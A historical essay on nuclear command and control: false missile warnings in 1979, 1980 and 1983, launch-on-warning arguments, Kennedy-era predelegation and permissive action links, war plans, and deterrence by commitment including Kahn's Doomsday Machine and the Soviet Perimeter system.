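At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers at the command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed in their seats. Then the display showed intercontinental missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

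The officers soon stopped believing the screens, Hart and Goldwater explain, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. Even so, the response continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong.

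Two days later, a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department still gave the cause as undetermined. NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, noted that some bomber crews had started their engines again.

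Investigators traced the error to a chip costing 46 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Engineers later fixed this poor design cheaply by changing the format of the test message and giving NORAD a display of its outgoing traffic. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again.

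The former defense secretary Robert Gates tells a more dramatic story in his memoirs, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributes the alarm to the test software of November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June 1980 at least as well, and he heard the story second-hand. If it is roughly true, Brzezinski had almost made up his mind before Carter knew about the warning.

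### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, at a time of high tension over new American missiles in Europe. The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more.

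Petrov thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He reported a false alarm. One of the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, RFE/RL reports. His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

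If Petrov had confirmed the warning, that alone would not have launched any missiles. The possible next step, which Chatham House calls a "preliminary command", would have readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order, but a higher decision-maker would still have had to give that order. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, likewise argues that the danger of such an event depends on doctrine, operations and command arrangements as well as on the alarm. Petrov probably spared the Soviet leadership a decision under extreme pressure, which is a large achievement, though smaller than preventing a nuclear war, as people often say he did. His reasoning was also partly a guess about American plans, since an attack meant to kill the leadership first might well have started with a few missiles.

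In all three cases the people at the consoles had good control and used it well. We can learn little from these cases about political control, because no president or general secretary had to make a decision.

### What a second sensor is worth

Arithmetic supports the officers' doubts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would therefore signal a real attack, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

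Suppose a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks and only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. The chance of an attack is then 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

That jump depends entirely on the two sensors failing independently. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both, such as a fault in a shared computer, the second sensor will confirm about 10,000 false alarms instead of 100, so its agreement adds very little evidence that an alarm is real.

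| What the leader knows | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm, no second report yet | 1% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.01% |
| Two alarms, faults fully independent | 91% |
| Two alarms, 1 false alarm in 100 has a shared cause | 47% |
| Two alarms, 1 false alarm in 10 has a shared cause | 9% |

For this reason the American system paired satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects. The direct lines from sensors to command posts mattered so much in 1979 and 1980 for the same reason. Several command posts received a warning from NORAD, but their screens counted as a single source because they all repeated the output of the same computers.

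By the same numbers, a government that launched on a single alarm would start a war by mistake about once every three years. If it waited to check for a second, independent alarm, it would do so about once in 2,700 years, and would miss only one more in every hundred real attacks. Few other changes could make a nuclear force so much safer, but a government can wait only if its weapons would survive an attack in the meantime.

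If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same sensor means a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real. Everyone has much better reason to believe the alarm because an attack was already more likely, even though the sensor's reliability has not changed.

### The case for launching on warning

Launching on warning is a cheap way to protect missiles in silos, because they leave before the enemy's warheads arrive. An attacker who expects to hit empty silos has little to gain. Schelling accepted that a force able to react within fifteen minutes might be a potent deterrent, and that an enemy who knew the president tended to distrust alarms might be less deterred.

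The command system is a more serious concern than the silos. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system early in an attack, leaving the country dependent on whatever was already in the air. A president who waits might find that the missiles have survived but there is no reliable way to send them an order. The Soviet government had the same fear and responded with Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system.

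Supporters can also cite Hart and Goldwater, who concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people judged the data at every step. A Warrior Maven article defending land-based missiles reports that its author, after nearly 40 years of seminars on nuclear policy, had met nobody who knew of a threat conference in which anyone asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon.

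The record is less reassuring than it looks, because the officers of 1979 and 1980 had good reasons to doubt the warnings. The data were implausible, the sensors had detected nothing, and no acute crisis led them to expect an attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that they might have been more nervous if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment. He also thinks that officials blamed a cheap chip and a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that officers busy looking for the source of stray data might have failed to recognise a real attack that followed it.

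After a warning, a government can protect its force by starting bomber engines or getting a command aircraft off the ground. Leaders can reverse these steps, unlike a missile launch, but a nervous enemy may misread them. In the Pentagon after the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond in kind. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The scholar Bruce Blair argues that American practice once required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened, and that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became an established part of American war plans.

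### Survivable forces and what they cost

The main reply to the case for launch on warning is that a country with missile submarines at sea does not need it, because the submarines can retaliate even if an attack destroys every silo. For such a country, launching on warning saves only part of the arsenal and requires an irreversible decision within a few minutes.

But submarines are expensive to build, and it is harder to get an order to a vessel under water than to a silo. Bombers in the air are also safe from a surprise attack, and for much of the 1960s the United States kept some aloft with live weapons. It ended these flights in 1968, after a bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. Survivable weapons also need a survivable command system, which costs still more. Hermann reports that specialists generally think stability would improve if both superpowers were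 confident that their command systems could survive an attack. American defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major programme to strengthen the country's command systems.

An agreement can sometimes also give leaders more time to decide. The Pershing II missiles that the United States placed in West Germany in the 1980s could have hit much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. The 1987 treaty that removed them gave Soviet leaders back some minutes without any new bunkers or radars.

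So the reply is strong if a government has both hidden weapons and a command that will survive the first strike. It is much weaker if the government lacks either, because waiting would then mean trusting its enemy.

### The hotline

Leaders who have time to check an alarm can also ask the other side about it. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages, although films show it as a red telephone. Schelling called it "at least a ceremony" that acknowledged the problem. The two governments revised the agreement in 1971 and in 1976, the second time in a protocol that apparently remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

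The hotline is most useful for explaining an accident, such as a stray missile or an unplanned explosion. It is less useful to a leader who suspects a deliberate attack, because a government that had launched one would deny it. Writing, translating and answering a message also takes up much of the half hour before warheads arrive. The hotline therefore suits leaders whose forces can survive a delay, but does little for those who must launch before impact.

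A fast line does not ensure a useful conversation either. Five days after the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message through his ambassador, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials argued for weeks over how sharp the reply should be, and on 4 December a State Department official delivered one that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He had already warned that such false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

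### American and Russian postures in 2026

The United States still keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, ready to launch within minutes of a president's order. It also keeps submarines at sea, but its bombers have not been on continuous nuclear alert since 1991. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review retained the ability to launch during an attack but stated that the country does not rely on it, because its forces can withstand a first strike.

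Russia also has silo missiles on alert, submarines, and road-mobile missiles that can disperse from their bases. The nuclear doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 says Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning but does not require it.

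## Nuclear locks and war plans under Kennedy

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he could not fully control the nuclear force he inherited. Some commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Allied pilots sat on runways in aircraft that carried American bombs. The plan for nuclear war gave him few options other than one enormous attack. Over the next three years his officials tried to recover some control with coded locks and new war plans.

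### Permission in advance

Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, gave commanders advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in case a Soviet attack killed him or cut his communications, a practice called predelegation. According to National Security Archive historian Burr (2001), Eisenhower approved such instructions for air defence in the mid-1950s. He extended them to top commanders in late 1959 (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998).

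The journalist Eric Schlosser (2014) writes in *Almost Everything in "Dr. Strangelove" Was True* that Air Force pilots could fire nuclear rockets at Soviet bombers heading for the United States. He adds that about half a dozen senior commanders could use far more powerful weapons if their forces were under attack and they had no time or means to reach the president.

The permission had limits. The draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) allowed only as many weapons as were necessary, none larger than necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A president who survived and regained contact could therefore still have stopped some of the attack.

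Without predelegation, an enemy might have disarmed the United States by destroying Washington. According to the National Security Archive, presidents also meant the instructions to prevent impulsive use, except in air defence, where they accepted almost automatic use. Written conditions may restrain a commander who would otherwise have to improvise, but he must still judge whether they apply when he knows very little. The 1959 instructions, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, mainly covered a nuclear attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Defense Department. A commander at a distant headquarters could find it hard to tell whether the capital had been destroyed or a radio link had failed.

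McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, saw this danger within days of taking office. In a memorandum of 30 January 1961, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, he warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, still seem to have kept the instructions in force.

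### American bombs on allied aircraft

American law originally placed nuclear weapons in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. By 1961 the commission held less than a tenth of the stockpile, according to a paper sent to the White House in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*. The armed forces held the rest, and many of those weapons were in Europe for NATO allies to use.

The president could not legally transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or congressional approval, so the weapons formally remained in American custody. In practice, this custody meant a few American soldiers standing near another country's aircraft. Some of these aircraft were on quick-reaction alert, fuelled and loaded beside the runway. As late as April 1962, American custodians at allied air bases did not control who entered the fenced areas around the weapons and had to rely on local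 troops to deal with intruders.

In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, went to see the arrangements with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retells Agnew's recollection of one airbase where German fighter-bombers stood loaded with American bombs. Agnew asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The sentry was not sure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

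Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, sent Kennedy a summary of the committee's findings on 15 February 1961. Its members had inspected more than fifteen installations in eight countries, and in the letter the committee called the custody system "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). Holifield later explained that he was also thinking of sabotage, unstable allied governments and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which part of an allied army might seize the weapons.

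According to a 1965 newspaper story, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, an official asked Kennedy in late 1961 whether he realised that "a Belgian pilot could start World War III". The story says nobody had told Kennedy specifically about the arrangements before then. That is hard to believe, since Holifield's letter had reached the White House months earlier, but the story describes the same danger that the committee had reported.

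### One plan for almost every war

Until 1960 the Air Force and the Navy planned their nuclear attacks separately and often aimed at the same places. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, combined these attacks into one plan. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, oversaw the work. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the first version, which took effect in 1961, as essentially a massive nuclear strike.

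The full force had more than 3,000 weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that it would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, and about 104 million in China (Unredacted, *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*, 2011). It would also kill more than two million people in Poland, where the targets were Soviet air defences. The smaller alert force alone would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties.

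Much of this destruction served no military purpose. According to the National Security Archive, a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki, but SIOP-62 assigned three 80-kiloton weapons, with twelve times the explosive power, to a Russian city of the same size. Top commanders called the plan a "hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". Eisenhower had approved it, but reportedly said it frightened the devil out of him.

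Kennedy received his briefing on the plan on 13 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). The plan's options mostly varied the time available to prepare, and therefore the number of bombers and missiles ready to go, rather than offering a choice between a small war and a large one. According to an article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in the blog post *Wednesday, September 13, 1961* (2011), a smaller attack was impossible even if the president wanted one, because of how the plan was built into Strategic Air Command's logistics and training.

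The technical reason was that bombers relied on other weapons to destroy air defences before they arrived, and they had to avoid one another's explosions. If a president removed part of the attack, crews in another part might fly into intact defences. The Russian staff had raised a similar objection to partial mobilisation in 1914. Both objections were partly true, because the planners had prepared only for the large war.

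### How a permissive action link works

Americans call the coded lock on a nuclear weapon a permissive action link. For the weapon to explode, electrical signals must reach the detonators in its high explosive. The lock keeps a switch in the arming circuit open until someone enters the right number.

A thief who tries one combination every ten seconds can get through all 1,000 combinations of a three-digit lock in less than three hours. Soldiers could retake the airfield in that time, but a mutinous regiment might hold out longer. If the code has six digits and the mechanism disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, the thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Later American locks combined longer codes with a limit on attempts. Engineers also moved the lock deeper into the weapon to stop a thief from cutting around it.

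The lock can block a weapon's use, but it cannot fire the weapon or choose its target. It lets a German squadron guard a bomb, load it and practise with it without being able to explode it. Political control therefore depends mainly on who holds the code. The president has a veto if the code is kept in the White House, but loses it to an officer at the airbase who has the same code.

### From an inspection to a presidential order

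Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, and the laboratories began to develop one soon after the committee's tour. Meanwhile, according to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. On 31 August 1961, Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in NATO (*The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, the Archive's commentary, reprinted by OpEdNews).

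His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- to stop a single psychotic individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
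- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a captured weapon, because that would require a device to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner proposed an electromechanical lock with a preset number for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. For bombs that could not easily take one, he proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. He left out the Davy Crockett, a tiny nuclear weapon for infantry, and officials later found that the locks were too heavy for it.

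Wiesner gave Kennedy a choice of five programmes for fitting locks to nuclear weapons. The smallest, covering the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, would cost just under $3 million and finish in June 1963. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those for American forces and for naval aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962, having decided that American forces needed locks as well as allied ones.

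### Resistance from soldiers and from Congress

Many officers disliked this decision. In September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed it with the Joint Committee in a closed session. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he said that a nuclear war would disrupt communications, and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He told the members that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a rushed device.

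The committee largely agreed with him, although it had originally proposed the locks. Holifield had wanted them as protection against spies, saboteurs and unreliable allies. He objected to locks on American ships, where the weapons were already entirely in American hands and a lock might cause delay. The White House wanted locks because it worried about officers of any nationality acting without orders.

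Lemnitzer's concern about communications had some basis. The committee had found one base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that a code could travel by whatever route an order to fire would use, and that any proper control required such a route anyway. He added that in an emergency the government could release the codes to the American custodians, which would restore their earlier readiness.

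The first half of this answer is strong, but the second undermines much of the lock's purpose, because a government is most likely to release the codes in a severe crisis, when it has most reason to fear that somebody will act without orders. The lock still helps in peacetime, when the main danger is a thief or a madman, but a president who wants control during a crisis has to withhold the codes and accept the risk that Lemnitzer described.

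### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called this tension the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories, which developed many of the American safeguards, named its documentary *Always/Never* after the same two requirements. A missing code, a failed radio or a broken switch can prevent an authorised attack. Spare codes, extra commanders and simpler procedures make an authorised attack more certain, but they also create more ways for an unauthorised one to happen.

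The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." That is true of a code that somebody must send, but less true of other improvements. A hardened communications line helps a president order an attack or forbid one. A force that can survive an attack makes waiting for the code less dangerous, so its owner can accept a stricter lock.

American submarines show how the services weighed the two aims. For most of the Cold War, the officers of a missile submarine could launch without receiving a code to unlock the missiles. The rules required a valid order, and several officers had to cooperate, but no lock stopped them from launching without an order. The Navy worried that messages might not reach a submerged vessel, and it trusted a procedure that involved much of the crew. It did not fit a coded device until the 1990s. The device keeps a key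 needed for launching in a safe until the code arrives from outside the submarine.

Britain decided to do without such locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that, until the last Royal Air Force bombs were withdrawn in 1998, crews armed them with a key much like one for a bicycle lock. British missile submarines still need no code from London to launch. In the 1960s the Navy considered it offensive to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. Britain also had a strategic reason, because it is small, keeps few submarines at sea, and could lose its government to a handful of warheads. If only London held the code, an enemy might prevent the whole force from launching by destroying one city.

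In both navies, political control over a submarine at sea depended heavily on the discipline of its officers. No British or American crew has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorization. That record supports the navies' trust in their officers, although peacetime patrols don't test how a crew would act if it were cut off from its government in a nuclear war.

The Minuteman missiles in American silos were a harder case because the Air Force wanted to be able to launch them within minutes. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to lock them until it had studied a feasibility report. Coded switches arrived in the early 1970s. According to Schlosser, the Air Force took them as an insult to its personnel. More than one source told him that every Minuteman site had the same launch code, 00000000,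 which the Air Force denies.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of nuclear command arrangements, was the best-known source of this story. He told Burr that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977, which is compatible with the story if the switches were in place but the number was no secret. Blair's service in the silos gives his testimony weight, but the other evidence is mostly people's recollections, and there is an official denial. If the story is true, the Air Force installed the president's locks but let the crews know how to open them. Blair also said that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order and sent it to the whole missile force, which a lock on their own missile would not have prevented.

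Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, writes that even presidents and defense secretaries often did not know how varied and large the dangers were. A president could hardly weigh "always" against "never" if nobody told him how the military services had balanced them.

### The search for more options

Locks could keep a weapon from being used without an order, but they did not give a president the option of a smaller attack than one that would kill half the Soviet population. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, was appalled by the existing war plan, SIOP-62, and set out to change it.

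Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told NATO ministers in 1962 that a "controlled response" offered some hope of limiting the damage if deterrence failed. The revised plan, SIOP-63, distinguished attacks on Soviet nuclear forces from attacks on other military targets and on cities. It also let a president withhold strikes on cities and on the Soviet leadership, so that the Soviet Union would still have cities to protect and leaders who could order a halt. A team briefed Kennedy on the plan in September 1962, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

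The plan gave Kennedy less choice in practice than it appeared to. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) points out that its first version remained massively destructive. Many military targets lay near cities, and fallout would drift over people who were not targets. A president with only minutes to decide might also be unable to weigh the options.

The most serious objection was that a smaller nuclear attack is easier to order. A White House aide had already proposed one. According to the National Security Archive, the economist Carl Kaysen, who worked for Bundy, was so disturbed by the scale of SIOP-62 that in the summer of 1961 he studied a limited first strike on the Soviet Union. He proposed using a few dozen bombers against Soviet nuclear bases, and thought the raid itself might kill fewer than a million people. Kaysen had started out looking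 for a way to avoid a catastrophe, but his plan for starting a nuclear war was one a president might conceivably accept. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, was furious when he heard about it, according to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983).

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a president who has only an all-out plan would use it in 1 grave crisis out of 100. A president who also has a limited option would use that option in 4 out of 100 and would never begin with an all-out attack. If a limited attack itself kills relatively few people, almost all the expected deaths come from all-out war. The limited option then saves lives on average only if fewer than one in four limited attacks leads to all-out war.

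In general, the chance of escalation must be smaller than the first probability of use divided by the second. Supporters of flexible options think that leaders would use them rarely and that both sides would have strong reasons to stop. Critics think that leaders would use them more readily, and that nobody could keep such a war limited while warheads were destroying radars and command posts. There has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear powers, so neither supporters nor critics have evidence for the most important figure, the chance of escalation.

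The calculation leaves out deterrence. An enemy may not believe that an American president would sacrifice New York over a small attack in Germany, and a limited option could make the threat more believable. But a plan to destroy Soviet missiles and spare Soviet cities works best if the United States fires before those missiles are launched, so it would have increased the pressure to act quickly.

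McNamara became less enthusiastic about striking military targets. The Air Force used the idea to ask for more missiles, since there was no obvious limit to the number of targets. By 1964 McNamara was publicly stressing the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society after any attack, although the war plans still contained options. President Nixon's officials returned to the problem in the 1970s and ordered smaller options, and critics made the same objection again.

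The case for some flexibility is still stronger than the case for SIOP-62. If a single warhead had struck an American base, perhaps by mistake, a president with only the all-out plan would have had to choose between killing more than 200 million people and making no nuclear reply. Planners who want limited war to be hard to start can set strict rules for using limited options, rather than making an all-out attack the only option.

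### What the locks could and could not do

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the NATO lock programme was far from its planned completion date. Kennedy expected that he might have to attack the missiles, and that the Soviet Union might then attack the American Jupiters in Turkey. He insisted on a new order to the Jupiter crews not to fire without his specific authority, although the Joint Chiefs thought the standing instructions were enough. A lock would have given Kennedy some assurance even if an officer under attack forgot the order or chose to disobey it.

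The programme spread through the American forces in Europe over the following years. In March 1963 the White House gave it the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Greece and Turkey, which both had American weapons on their territory, came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. This was close to what Holifield's committee had feared, and locked weapons were clearly safer there than bombs guarded by one uncertain sentry. It is harder to say how many disasters the locks prevented, because nobody is known to have tried to steal or fire an American weapon in Europe before the locks were installed.

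The locks did little to limit the authority that presidents had already delegated. A commander with predelegated permission was acting within his orders, but he would also need the code to use a locked weapon. Withholding the code would have cancelled his permission in practice, while giving it to him in advance would have left Bundy's worry unresolved.

A lock also could not test whether an order was sensible. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The codes and procedures he was learning could establish that an order was authentic, but by design they gave him no part in judging whether it was sensible. The president can still order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or the defense secretary.

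## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for giving up choice

Locks, protected missiles and alternative war plans were meant to give leaders more say over nuclear weapons. Schelling wanted leaders to have time to wait, but he also saw that a leader in a dispute may do better with less choice. In the 1980s the Soviet Union partly acted on that idea with a system called Perimeter, which could order retaliation after the country's leaders were dead.

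### Why a leader might want fewer options

A threat works only if the other side believes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasts two British threats. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first worked out whether fighting was worthwhile. The threat to go to war with Germany over Poland was a matter of policy, and a government that has to decide whether to fight may decide not to. American promises to risk nuclear war over Berlin had the same weakness.

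Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up a later choice so that others believe a threat or promise. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees the smoke knows that the army will have to fight. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

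An example with invented numbers shows how this can help a country. Suppose the country rates the loss of a border province as a harm of 10 and a nuclear war as a harm of 100. Once an enemy has seized the province, starting a nuclear war would only make matters worse for the country, so an enemy who understands this will ignore the threat. But if the country has already handed the response to a machine that nobody can switch off, it can no longer choose to accept the loss. An enemy who invades then faces certain war, and so has good reason not to invade.

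The machine may also start a war by mistake, or the enemy may attack despite it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of losing the province over ten years without the machine, an expected loss of 2. The machine is worth having only if the chance of its starting a war over those ten years is below 2 per cent. If the war would kill everybody, a loss we put at 10,000, the limit falls to 0.02 per cent.

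Schelling's milder version was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps, such as sending in troops or raising the alert, that make a war nobody wants more likely. Schelling could therefore argue for stability and still write that "some instability can induce prudence". He also applied his canoe comparison to limited war. Conversable Economist's *Fighting in a Canoe* (2022) quotes the passage, in which he says that a man who gives way in a fight in a canoe may be more afraid of the water than of the next blow.

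Some analysts worried that "too much stability" would let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe without fearing a nuclear response. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Schelling wrote that this issue seemed to disappear after the Cuban crisis of 1962.

A leader can also pretend to have given up a choice. Athenarium quotes one of Schelling's examples, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 warning that "our rockets will fly automatically". The Soviet Union had no automatic launch system at the time.

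### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described the extreme case in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In the extract printed as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines a $10 billion device that could kill everyone on Earth. It sits thousands of feet underground, and a computer linked to hundreds of sensors sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States. Barring programming errors, a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would also destroy his own country.

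Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, which he later helped to found. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first few, but Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed, for whatever reason, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could stop it. He did not think giving leaders the trigger would solve the problem, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

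Kahn also thought that building the machine would be about the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking. He thought most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or even surrender, than build it.

He then considered a machine that would enforce a list of prohibitions. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine with its own list, and the first item on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine. Committing first helps a side if the other can still give way, but neither side can give way once both have committed to incompatible demands.

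According to the magazine that printed the extract, Kahn meant the device as a caricature of the common belief that any nuclear war would automatically be all-out. He was more worried about what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which the two sides would automatically destroy each other if deterrence failed. He wrote that this idea was dangerous because people no longer found it bizarre. The war plan that Kennedy inherited a year later was close to this arrangement, although a president still had to give the order.

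### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation. American presidents had dealt with the same fear by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons (predelegation). Blair writes that predelegation was anathema to the Soviet political culture of centralized control, so the government dug deep command bunkers and automated part of its retaliation instead.

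Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of making Perimeter work. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system as "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985.

Perimeter did nothing until someone switched it on. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. He wrote that in a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocked the missiles. This message would let the station order a launch by itself.

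*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a journalist's account that relies heavily on Yarynich, describes the next steps most fully. Once someone had switched the system on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors registered one, Thompson writes, the system checked whether any links to the general staff's war room still worked. If any did, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably still alive. If no link worked, according to Thompson, authority to launch passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

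Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, points out that this officer would rank far below someone like Petrov. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the standard history, reports that Soviet leaders considered a version with no crew but decided against it.

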